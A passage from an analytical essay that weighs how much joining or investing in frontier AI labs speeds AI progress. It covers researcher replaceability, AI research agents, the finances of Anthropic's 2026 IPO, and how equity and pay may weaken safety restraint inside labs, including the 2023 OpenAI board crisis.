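But the runner-up may then take a job at another lab, displacing someone else, who goes to a third. The chain ends when someone gives up on working in AI or when a lab creates a job it otherwise wouldn't have. Labs that double their staff every year must be creating many jobs.

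Supply and demand suggest that when one person refuses to work at the labs, other hires only partly make up for it. The labs have to pay slightly more to attract people, which draws in other candidates but also makes the labs hire slightly fewer. If labs and candidates respond equally strongly to pay, each refusal reduces the labs' staff by half a person, or 13 minutes a year in the example.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, thinks that replaceability is a weak excuse for taking a harmful job. In an article last substantially revised in August 2024, it argues that a job offer is itself a reason to think the candidate would do the work better than the employer's next choice. This is true, but the difference may be tiny if there are many applicants. It also points out that labs pay very well and hire quickly, which suggests that they are short of talent. This is stronger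 evidence, since a company with plenty of equally good applicants would have little reason to pay so much.

80,000 Hours advises people to decide case by case whether to take a job at an AI lab. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, which it thinks covers the great majority of jobs at these companies, including marketing and design. It makes exceptions for roles such as safety research, information security and drafting the company's safety policies. It also considers fine-tuning finished models less harmful than building larger ones. That distinction is weaker now, because labs put substantial resources into post-training, which is one of the ways they make models more capable.

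Others believe that nobody should do work that accelerates AI while there is no plan to make it safe. Pointing out that someone else would do the work anyway doesn't refute them, because they object to taking part. Most people would refuse to drive for a burglary even if the gang had another driver ready, and 80,000 Hours agrees that this common-sense view has a lot of force. But someone who accepts it still has to find out whether a particular safety job accelerates AI, and people disagree about which safety research has reduced risk overall.

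Defenders of safety roles reply that people inside a lab can study the strongest models, use more compute, and work directly with those who decide how to release a system. They also say these jobs are hard to fill, which matters because being replaceable reduces the good a person does by joining a lab as well as the harm. An engineer who thinks the lab would have found someone equally good to build its models should assume the same about its safety team, unless she has reason to think safety researchers are scarcer.

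80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that slowing AI development now could make it more abrupt later. If the world's stock of chips kept growing during the delay, researchers who resumed work could scale up very quickly. But much of the demand for chips comes from AI labs, so a real slowdown would probably slow that growth too.

### Star researchers

This section has so far counted all researchers equally, as Whitfill and Wu do. Tadepalli objects that if more researchers could always make up for less ability, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

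Even if a star were equivalent to many ordinary researchers, hiring one would have a modest effect. In the 3,000-person lab, someone worth 100 of her colleagues would gain the lab just under two days a year. She would have to be worth about 2,100 of them to gain it 30 days. The formula can't account for a researcher who has an idea that no number of her colleagues would have had.

In Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's model, an industry's growth depends on the ablest person in it, because everyone else can soon build on the best technique anyone has found. If AI research works like this, one exceptionally able researcher joining a lab may matter more than a thousand average recruits. A lab is also less likely to find an equally good replacement for that person. But rival groups often arrive at similar ideas at about the same time, and when they do, even a star finds an idea only months before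 another group would have.

A small advantage in ability is worth a great deal to a company with large bills. A researcher who had cut OpenAI's research and development payments to Microsoft by 1 percent in 2025 would have saved OpenAI more than $100 million. This could explain why a few people get very high pay even if most hires make little difference. The private race for wealth may therefore matter less to top researchers than to others, since many of them are already rich enough not to worry about ending up in an underclass.

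### Do AI agents replace an extra human?

AI agents now do some of the work a new recruit would have done. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running 3.1 workdays for every human workday. By October the figure was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

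eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures show how much work researchers delegate to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. Agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference.

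In Tadepalli's model, agents could either raise or lower the value of another human researcher. The model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes that a lab needs both. As agents become plentiful, the human tasks become the bottleneck. Even with unlimited agents, the lab's maximum research output is proportional to its human staff, so 10 percent more people raise the limit by 10 percent. But once AI can do nearly all the tasks, the work of agents is just added to the work of people. If each of the 5.7 agent workdays per human workday were as good as a human one, the 3,000-person lab would already have the equivalent of 20,100 researchers, and one more human would gain it about 4 minutes a year instead of 26.

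OpenAI still seems closer to the bottleneck case. Humans had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed in the six months to July, and the agents did very little high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and said that people had come up with the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model that they discussed. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

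If people are the bottleneck, faster progress makes each of them more valuable. The Rundown AI reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. At that pace, the 26 minutes that an extra researcher gains contain about as much progress as 50 minutes did at the historical rate.

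OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. The productivity gain needed to make up for that loss depends on how much the lost colleagues contributed. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents must make the remaining people about 67 percent more productive. If the elasticity of output with respect to team size is 0.15, a gain of 8 percent is enough. The survey measures how much agents are worth to a team, and a team that values its agents highly might still badly want another good researcher.

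Human recruits would matter much less if AI could keep accelerating its own development without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made research 15 percent more productive. (This figure is unrelated to the 0.15 in the example.) Anthropic engineers estimate that AI has made them four times as productive, which is probably too high, and even that estimate implies a gain of only about 9 percent per point. However, the effect seems to be growing, and the calculation predates the surge in agent use in the autumn of 2026.

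Agents also use money and chips that could go to people. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at customer prices. This growth fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At the October rate, 250 working days of use comes to $600,000, about a senior engineer's salary. Each new researcher who works this way needs chips that her colleagues could have used for their own agents or experiments.

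For now, agents probably raise the value of researchers who are good at choosing problems and judging results, and lower the value of those who would mostly have written routine code or fixed broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. People who switch to AI from other fields are likely to start with routine work, so agents may already be reducing the contribution of the recruits who would otherwise add most to the labs' research.

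## How private investment speeds up AI progress

Researchers and AI agents both need chips to test their ideas, and frontier labs spend most of their money on chips. An investor who buys newly issued shares in a lab helps pay for them. But invested money can take two years or more to make a model more capable, and some of it never does.

### From a share purchase to a better model

A lab receives an investor's money within days. Anthropic's share sale closed on 20 November 2026, the day after trading began. The lab may then leave the money in the bank. In October, Anthropic still had most of the money from earlier investors in the bank.

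Turning cash into working chips usually takes much longer. Amazon built a data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* traces the construction from satellite images and permits. Builders started clearing land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, 16 months later. Epoch AI expects the next fourteen to open in March 2028, almost two years after their foundations appeared. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus 2 data centre faster, in 12 months.

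A late power connection, permit or chip delivery can hold up any of these projects. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory to processors) limited chip production in 2025. Lenders also release money only as fast as equipment arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google's TPU chips for Anthropic to lease, but are paying it out in about 16 stages as the racks are ready.

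A lab that needs compute quickly can rent chips that are already running. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that this cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. Renting gives the lab compute sooner, but most of that compute would otherwise have gone to other users.

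The lab then divides its compute between serving customers and research. Of the money Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Only a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development goes to the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, in periods from the second half of 2024 into 2025, compared with OpenAI's 10 percent in 2024. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never release. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual computing than of the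 spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Extra chips add little to this experimental work if a lab is short of good ideas to test, and extra researchers add little if they have to wait for chips.

### How much of the progress comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. They gathered data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each, they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

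log-odds of a correct answer = constant + *β* × log(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period effect represents methods that spread through the whole industry, and the company effect represents a developer's own techniques, its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to one model.

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Twice as much compute would raise it from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

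Training compute for the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Better methods shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. In the equation, the growth in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 18, and the shared methods multiply them by 2. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The share explained by compute rose from 77 percent for the best model of the first period to 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period.

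Compute matters less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 percent of the differences in scores, and a single company can release two models whose efficiency differs 40-fold. A small developer can therefore do a lot with clever methods, but a lab that wants the most capable model needs money for compute.

The result is strong evidence about models up to early 2025 but weaker evidence about later ones. GPT-4.5 came out before labs put most of their current effort into reinforcement learning, and the estimates leave out the compute a model uses when it reasons at length before answering. On a second test, of difficult mathematics, compute's share was somewhat smaller, at about 74 percent. The equation also attributes better methods entirely to ingenuity, although labs needed compute for the experiments that led to them. Counting that compute would make money look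 even more important.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at the experiments directly. He uses a model in which the pace of improvement in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

so that doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37 percent. METR had attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The exponents are assumptions, though he says that the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

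### New shares and second-hand shares

All of this applies directly only to money from a primary sale, in which the company issues new shares. The November offering was almost entirely primary. Anthropic (2026) reported that it sold 1,103 million shares to the public for $91.6 billion, while existing shareholders sold another 24 million for about $2 billion and kept the money.

Someone who buys Anthropic shares through a broker today is almost certainly buying them from another investor. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, but Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that that day's trades were between investors and did not change how much money Anthropic had raised.

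Buying shares from existing shareholders can still help a lab by holding up its share price. Suppose demand from small investors keeps the price 1 percent higher than it would otherwise be. If Anthropic later issues 500 million new shares at around $89, it raises about $445 million more. The higher price also lets it offer a recruit $2 million in stock with fewer shares, and lenders may see a company with a high market value as a safer borrower.

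These effects are indirect. A higher share price brings in cash only if the lab sells more shares, and it attracts researchers only if they care about equity. Spending $10,000 on second-hand shares therefore probably adds far less compute than spending it on new ones.

### What the Anthropic offering could buy

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) at $81.3 billion and a private placement, a sale to a few selected buyers, at $26 billion, for a total of $107.3 billion. Epoch AI earlier valued the New Carlisle data centre at about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of power, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*. At that price, the combined sum would pay for three such data centres, with 3.3 gigawatts in all.

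This overstates the extra compute, partly because the price is out of date. Epoch AI now puts New Carlisle at $39.3 billion for 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar figure, $38 billion, for a typical one-gigawatt data centre.

Some of the money had also been promised already. Google bought $10 billion of shares in the private placement, but these replaced an equal amount of financing it had previously agreed to provide. AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards an earlier promise. But the headline figure excludes extra shares that the banks running the sale later bought under an option. Zinner reports that, including those shares, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. Subtracting the $12.5 billion from Google and AMD leaves about $104.5 billion.

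Anthropic had also ordered a great deal of compute before the sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's commitments totaled $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. If the new money goes toward the first year's payments, it will fund compute that Anthropic would have received anyway.

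| Money counted | Billions of dollars | Gigawatts at $38 billion each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline proceeds | 107.3 | 2.8 |
| Cash kept, less what Google and AMD had already promised | 104.5 | 2.8 |
| The same, less bills due by September 2027 | 33.8 | 0.9 |

Even the last row may be too high, because Anthropic had $131 billion before the offering and could have paid those bills without it. The extra compute is only what Anthropic orders now that it would not have ordered otherwise, and no published figure shows how much that is. However, Anthropic may have signed some of its earlier contracts because it expected the offering to succeed, in which case the investors' money had an effect before they paid it.

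Borrowing could move the figure in the opposite direction. Anthropic did not have to find the $34.5 billion for its TPU chips, because lenders accepted its promise to make lease payments for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5 percent on the part without a guarantee, which is repaid last. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year, which is small compared with Anthropic's compute spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. A large cash reserve therefore helps more by reassuring suppliers than by lowering interest rates.

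### Whose money is it?

Individuals probably supplied a small part of the money Anthropic raised in its public offering. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company considered reserving 15 to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors. If Anthropic reserved that much, and individuals bought all of it, they put in between $14.0 billion and $18.7 billion. SpaceX had set aside about 20 percent for individuals when it listed in June.

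Some of these individual investors presumably wanted protection against losing their jobs to AI, and others a quick profit or a share in a famous company. Ownership records don't include motives, so $18.7 billion is more of an upper limit on the money from people seeking that protection than an estimate of it. Individuals also own Anthropic through pension and index funds, but a manager or a formula determines which shares those funds hold.

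Technology companies are much larger investors. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google held 13.4 percent, not counting the banks' extra shares. Seven technology companies bought the $26 billion private placement, and five of them sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Some of their money will return to them when Anthropic pays for compute.

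The largest technology companies spend far more on data centres than any share offering raises. FactSet (2026) expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make capital investments of more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year. Individuals probably put the equivalent of less than 3 percent of that into Anthropic's offering. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the five companies borrowed $136 billion in 2025, enough to cover about a third of their capital spending. They paid for most of the rest with their own cash.

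Customers are the other big source of funding. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, well above its compute bill, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. According to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year by August, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026. Sales can therefore cover most of what Anthropic spends on compute today. Investors' money matters more for the compute it has ordered for later years.

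These figures don't include what employees contribute. When an engineer accepts part of her pay in shares, the lab can spend the cash it saves on chips. Anthropic's staff held equity worth about 15 percent of the company, which The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) valued at $1.5 trillion. Most of that equity's value comes from growth in the share price, not forgone salary. Still, people who want a stake in AI may have helped finance Anthropic more by working for it than by buying its shares.

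### Would another buyer have stepped in?

A lab can replace one investor's money with another's more easily than it can replace an unusual engineer. At New Carlisle, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, costs about $48,000, including its share of the building. An investor who buys $10,000 of new shares therefore pays for at most about a fifth of a chip. If other buyers would have taken 95 percent of her shares at the same price, she adds at most about a hundredth of a chip.

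The effect is larger if many people stay away at once, because the remaining buyers may want a lower price. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst quoted by Dina, thinks individuals care less about price than institutions do, which lets banks charge more for the whole offering. If the price had been 5 percent lower without individuals, Anthropic would have raised $5.9 billion less from the same number of shares, enough for about 0.16 gigawatts. If nobody had replaced them, it would have raised up to $18.7 billion less, enough for 0.5 gigawatts.

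Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) includes a forecast that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The forecast implies that its capacity grows roughly 2.75-fold a year. At that rate, an extra 0.16 gigawatts is worth about ten days of growth, and 0.5 gigawatts about a month. The real gain would be shorter, because Anthropic will have more compute by the time it can build new data centres.

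Even those figures rest on the assumption that a lower share price means less money raised. But Anthropic could have made up the difference by selling more shares. It raised the headline $107.3 billion by selling about 7 percent of the company. At half the price, it could have raised as much by selling 14 percent, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller stake. Reluctant investors limit a lab's growth only when its owners would rather grow more slowly than sell so much of the company.

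### When chips and power are scarce

Investors can't buy more chips than manufacturers produce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping supply. The hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30 percent by May. When compute is this scarce, part of every new dollar goes to chip makers and data center owners through higher prices.

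Frontier labs can get more compute by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a fifth of the world's AI compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have two fifths after two and a half years and four fifths after five. So for a few years investment could speed up frontier AI even if it produced no additional chips. Other users, such as smaller developers and university laboratories, would get less compute as a result.

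Once the labs have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but this takes years.

Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's borrowing that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If so, one more dollar does little at present, but investors may still have made a big difference overall. Lenders arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres in early 2026, before its revenue surged, because they expected the boom to continue. If they had all been as cautious as they are with ordinary young companies, finance could easily have been the limit.

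### If the boom ends in a crash

Heavy investment now could lead to much lower investment later. The five big technology companies' capital spending has grown by about 70 percent a year and their cash from operations by 23 percent. Epoch AI calculated that, on those trends, spending would exceed cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies are turning to outside money to fill the gap. The Decoder reports that they borrowed nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. If AI revenue disappoints, lenders could refuse to finance the next round of data centres when the companies most depend on them.

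The chips already running would still be there after a crash. In Epoch AI's cost model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, of which only $0.9 billion is for power, staff and other running costs. Once an owner has paid for the building and the chips, it makes sense to keep them running even if rents fall by three quarters. The first owners might go bankrupt, and the surviving labs could then rent the machines cheaply.

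Total compute would also keep growing, though more slowly. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, which means companies added about twice as much compute as existed at the start of the year. If they added the same amount each year after that, the stock would grow by about 67 percent in 2026 and 40 percent in 2027. Even if they added half as much, it would grow by about a third in 2026. These figures ignore old chips that wear out.

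Growth of a third is still a sharp slowdown for labs used to multiplying their compute each year. If compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues found, new capabilities would come much more slowly. AI chips also lose their value within a few years, unlike the railway lines left over from nineteenth-century booms. A long loss of confidence could eventually leave the world with less AI compute than steady investment would have provided.

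Whether the investment boom brings transformative AI closer depends on how far away that technology is. If it is a few years off, the compute that investors are paying for now will arrive in time to speed it up, whatever happens to those investors afterwards. If it is 15 years off, the chips from this boom will be scrap by then, and a crash that frightened investors away for a decade could delay it.

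## How personal stakes weaken restraint inside a lab

More staff and more money would bring powerful models sooner even if frontier labs stayed as careful as they are now. But labs may also become less careful, because people who own part of a lab can lose money when it delays or abandons a model. High pay and equity could weaken restraint by changing who applies, making it expensive to resign or speak out, distorting people's judgement of risk, and rewarding early release.

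### Higher pay changes who applies

Suppose 1,000 people would apply to a lab at any wage because they want to make AI safe. At ordinary pay, 500 other people also apply, so two thirds of the applicants are mission-driven. If the lab starts offering fortunes and the other group grows to 4,000, the mission-driven share drops to 20 percent, even though all 1,000 still apply. Interviews can only partly correct this. If 90 percent of the mission-driven candidates and half of the others pass, 31 percent of those who pass are mission-driven.

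Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if its stock fell to zero, according to *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026). Two former employees cited in the article said the company did not always ask this, and posts on Blind suggest that interviewers were doing so by 2025. Another source told Mills that chief executive Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

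*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed as it grew past 5,000 employees. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Some of its old allies outside the company now see it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

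An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and wants AI developers to compete on safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei spends up to 40 percent of his time on company culture.

Five people are a small sample, and former employees may be more disappointed than those who stayed. Growth could also explain the change, even if pay had no effect. Anthropic has added more than 4,000 people since the end of 2024, and there may not be that many committed safety researchers to hire. Much of the work is unrelated to research. At the start of November, the company was advertising about 120 sales jobs and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, Fore reports.

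Amodei argues that Anthropic's reputation attracts careful people. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes a blog post in which he wrote that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He has said that rivals get tired of hearing it and copy the practice. This is his own account, but it is plausible for people choosing between labs that pay about the same. So high pay could make the industry's staff less cautious on average while one lab still got the most cautious of them.

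Field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether higher pay deters public-spirited applicants. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a Mexican government programme that advertised the same jobs at different wages in different places. The higher wage attracted abler applicants who were no less committed to public service. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019), the prospect of higher earnings discouraged the most public-spirited candidates from applying for village health work in Uganda. Neither experiment offered anything close to the wealth at stake in an AI lab.

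### Leaving and speaking out become expensive

Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*, that he gave up all his equity by leaving two months before any of it would have vested.

An employee can normally keep her vested shares, but until she sells them she can still lose money by criticising the company. The loss from a fall in the share price is usually small, because one person's criticism rarely moves a huge company's share price. Even if the price fell by 1 percent, someone with $10 million in shares would lose only $100,000. She risks much more if the company can cancel her shares or stop her from selling them.

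In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that April, and expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

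Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore Altman's signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also let former employees take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff.

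Confidentiality agreements remained in place. That same month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports. They asked AI companies not to punish critics by withholding vested money. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who helped write the letter, discussed this "right to warn" in Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right* (2024).

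The exit agreements are good evidence that a lab used equity to discourage criticism, because the lab put the threat in writing. They are weaker evidence that equity stops people from resigning, because everyone who received one was already leaving. It is also hard to say how many people kept quiet. Kokotajlo and Coxon became known because they accepted the loss, but an engineer who stays silent to protect her shares has good reason not to tell anyone.

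People also stay for reasons other than money, such as liking their team or believing they can do more good inside the company than outside. Equity also becomes less of a reason to stay over time, because an engineer who has sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to quit. The financial pressure to stay is probably greatest on recent recruits with a lot of unvested equity and few savings.

### A stake can distort judgement

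An engineer with $10 million in shares may sincerely conclude that a model is safe partly because she wants it to be. Psychologists call this self-serving bias.

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) tested how taking a side biases judgment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Pairs of students took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both read the same evidence, predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and tried to negotiate a settlement. When the students knew their side before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent failed to settle. So most of the bias seems to have arisen while they were reading the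 evidence.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found something similar in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. Their participants estimated a company's value on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. They also gave private estimates, which favoured their own side even though they were paid more for accuracy.

The American housing bubble offers a useful comparison. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at the homes that managers in mortgage finance bought for themselves between 2004 and 2006. If these managers had known that the market was about to collapse, they should have sold or at least waited to buy. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more aggressively than comparable professionals outside the business, so they apparently believed in what they were selling.

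Such a bias should be worse for AI risk, because the evidence is ambiguous, the most serious failures have not happened yet, and the sums are thousands of times larger than a student's bonus. A lab also can't remove the bias by asking more people. Suppose ten reviewers estimate the chance that a model will cause serious harm, and each is typically wrong by three percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by about one point. But if they all own shares, and this lowers every estimate by three points, the average will be three points too low however many reviewers the lab adds.

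But the comparison with students has limits. Experimenters assigned the students to a side at random, while engineers choose their employer. If lab staff worry less about AI than outsiders do, the reason may be that optimists are more willing to take the job, and the same may be true of mortgage managers. Lab staff also have a stronger reason than the students to be honest with themselves, because a bad enough mistake could kill them and their families. The experiments show that a financial stake can bias sincere people, but they don't measure how large the bias is inside a lab.

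They do suggest some remedies. The students were less biased when they read the evidence before learning their side. Similarly, before anyone sees the test results, a lab could write down which ones would stop a release. In a later experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35 to 4 percent.

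### Owners gain from early release

Delaying a release costs a lab revenue. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, releasing it a month late costs roughly $570 million. That is less than 0.04 percent of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

Shareholders could lose much more if investors took the delay as a sign of lasting trouble. A 5 percent fall in the share price would reduce the company's value by $75 billion and the value of an employee's $10 million in shares by $500,000. Even a temporary fall matters to someone who is about to sell. If the price were 5 percent lower when the same employee sold her next $3.5 million of stock, after the 2026 earnings report, she would get $175,000 less, so she would be better off if any bad news about safety came out after she had sold.

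Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if a decision to put safety first hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Anthropic has some protection as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a social mission. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats.

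However, the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Tallarita gives the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, in which founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees. Founders and employees together own about a quarter of the company by value, but whether they could win the vote without outside help depends on how many votes their shares carry.

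*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) cites experts, originally interviewed by The Verge, who also doubt that the trust offers much protection. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the trustees have no say in day-to-day decisions. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said the founders and the trust hold the real power between them, so the public has to rely on them to balance society's interests. But if she is right, outside shareholders can't order a model release either. They can sell their shares, but that hurts the founders and staff only to the extent that they care about the share price.

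At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, whatever the business pressure. At the start of December, Anthropic had been a listed company for only about two weeks, so there was no public record yet of how it behaves when keeping such a promise would cost it money.

Labs can also rush for reasons that have nothing to do with shareholders. OpenAI has never been listed on a stock exchange, yet Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Murati did not think he was telling the truth. If her account is accurate, someone wanted to release the model faster than the rules allowed, though the reason could have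 been a rival's launch or impatience.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit, and its job was to put the company's public mission ahead of profit.

At the time, employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale would probably have closed the following month. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

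Investors pushed for Altman's return over the weekend, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then said it would hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him.

On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that, according to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. By the end of the day, 747 of about 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Meanwhile, investors were exploring legal action. Some also considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board.

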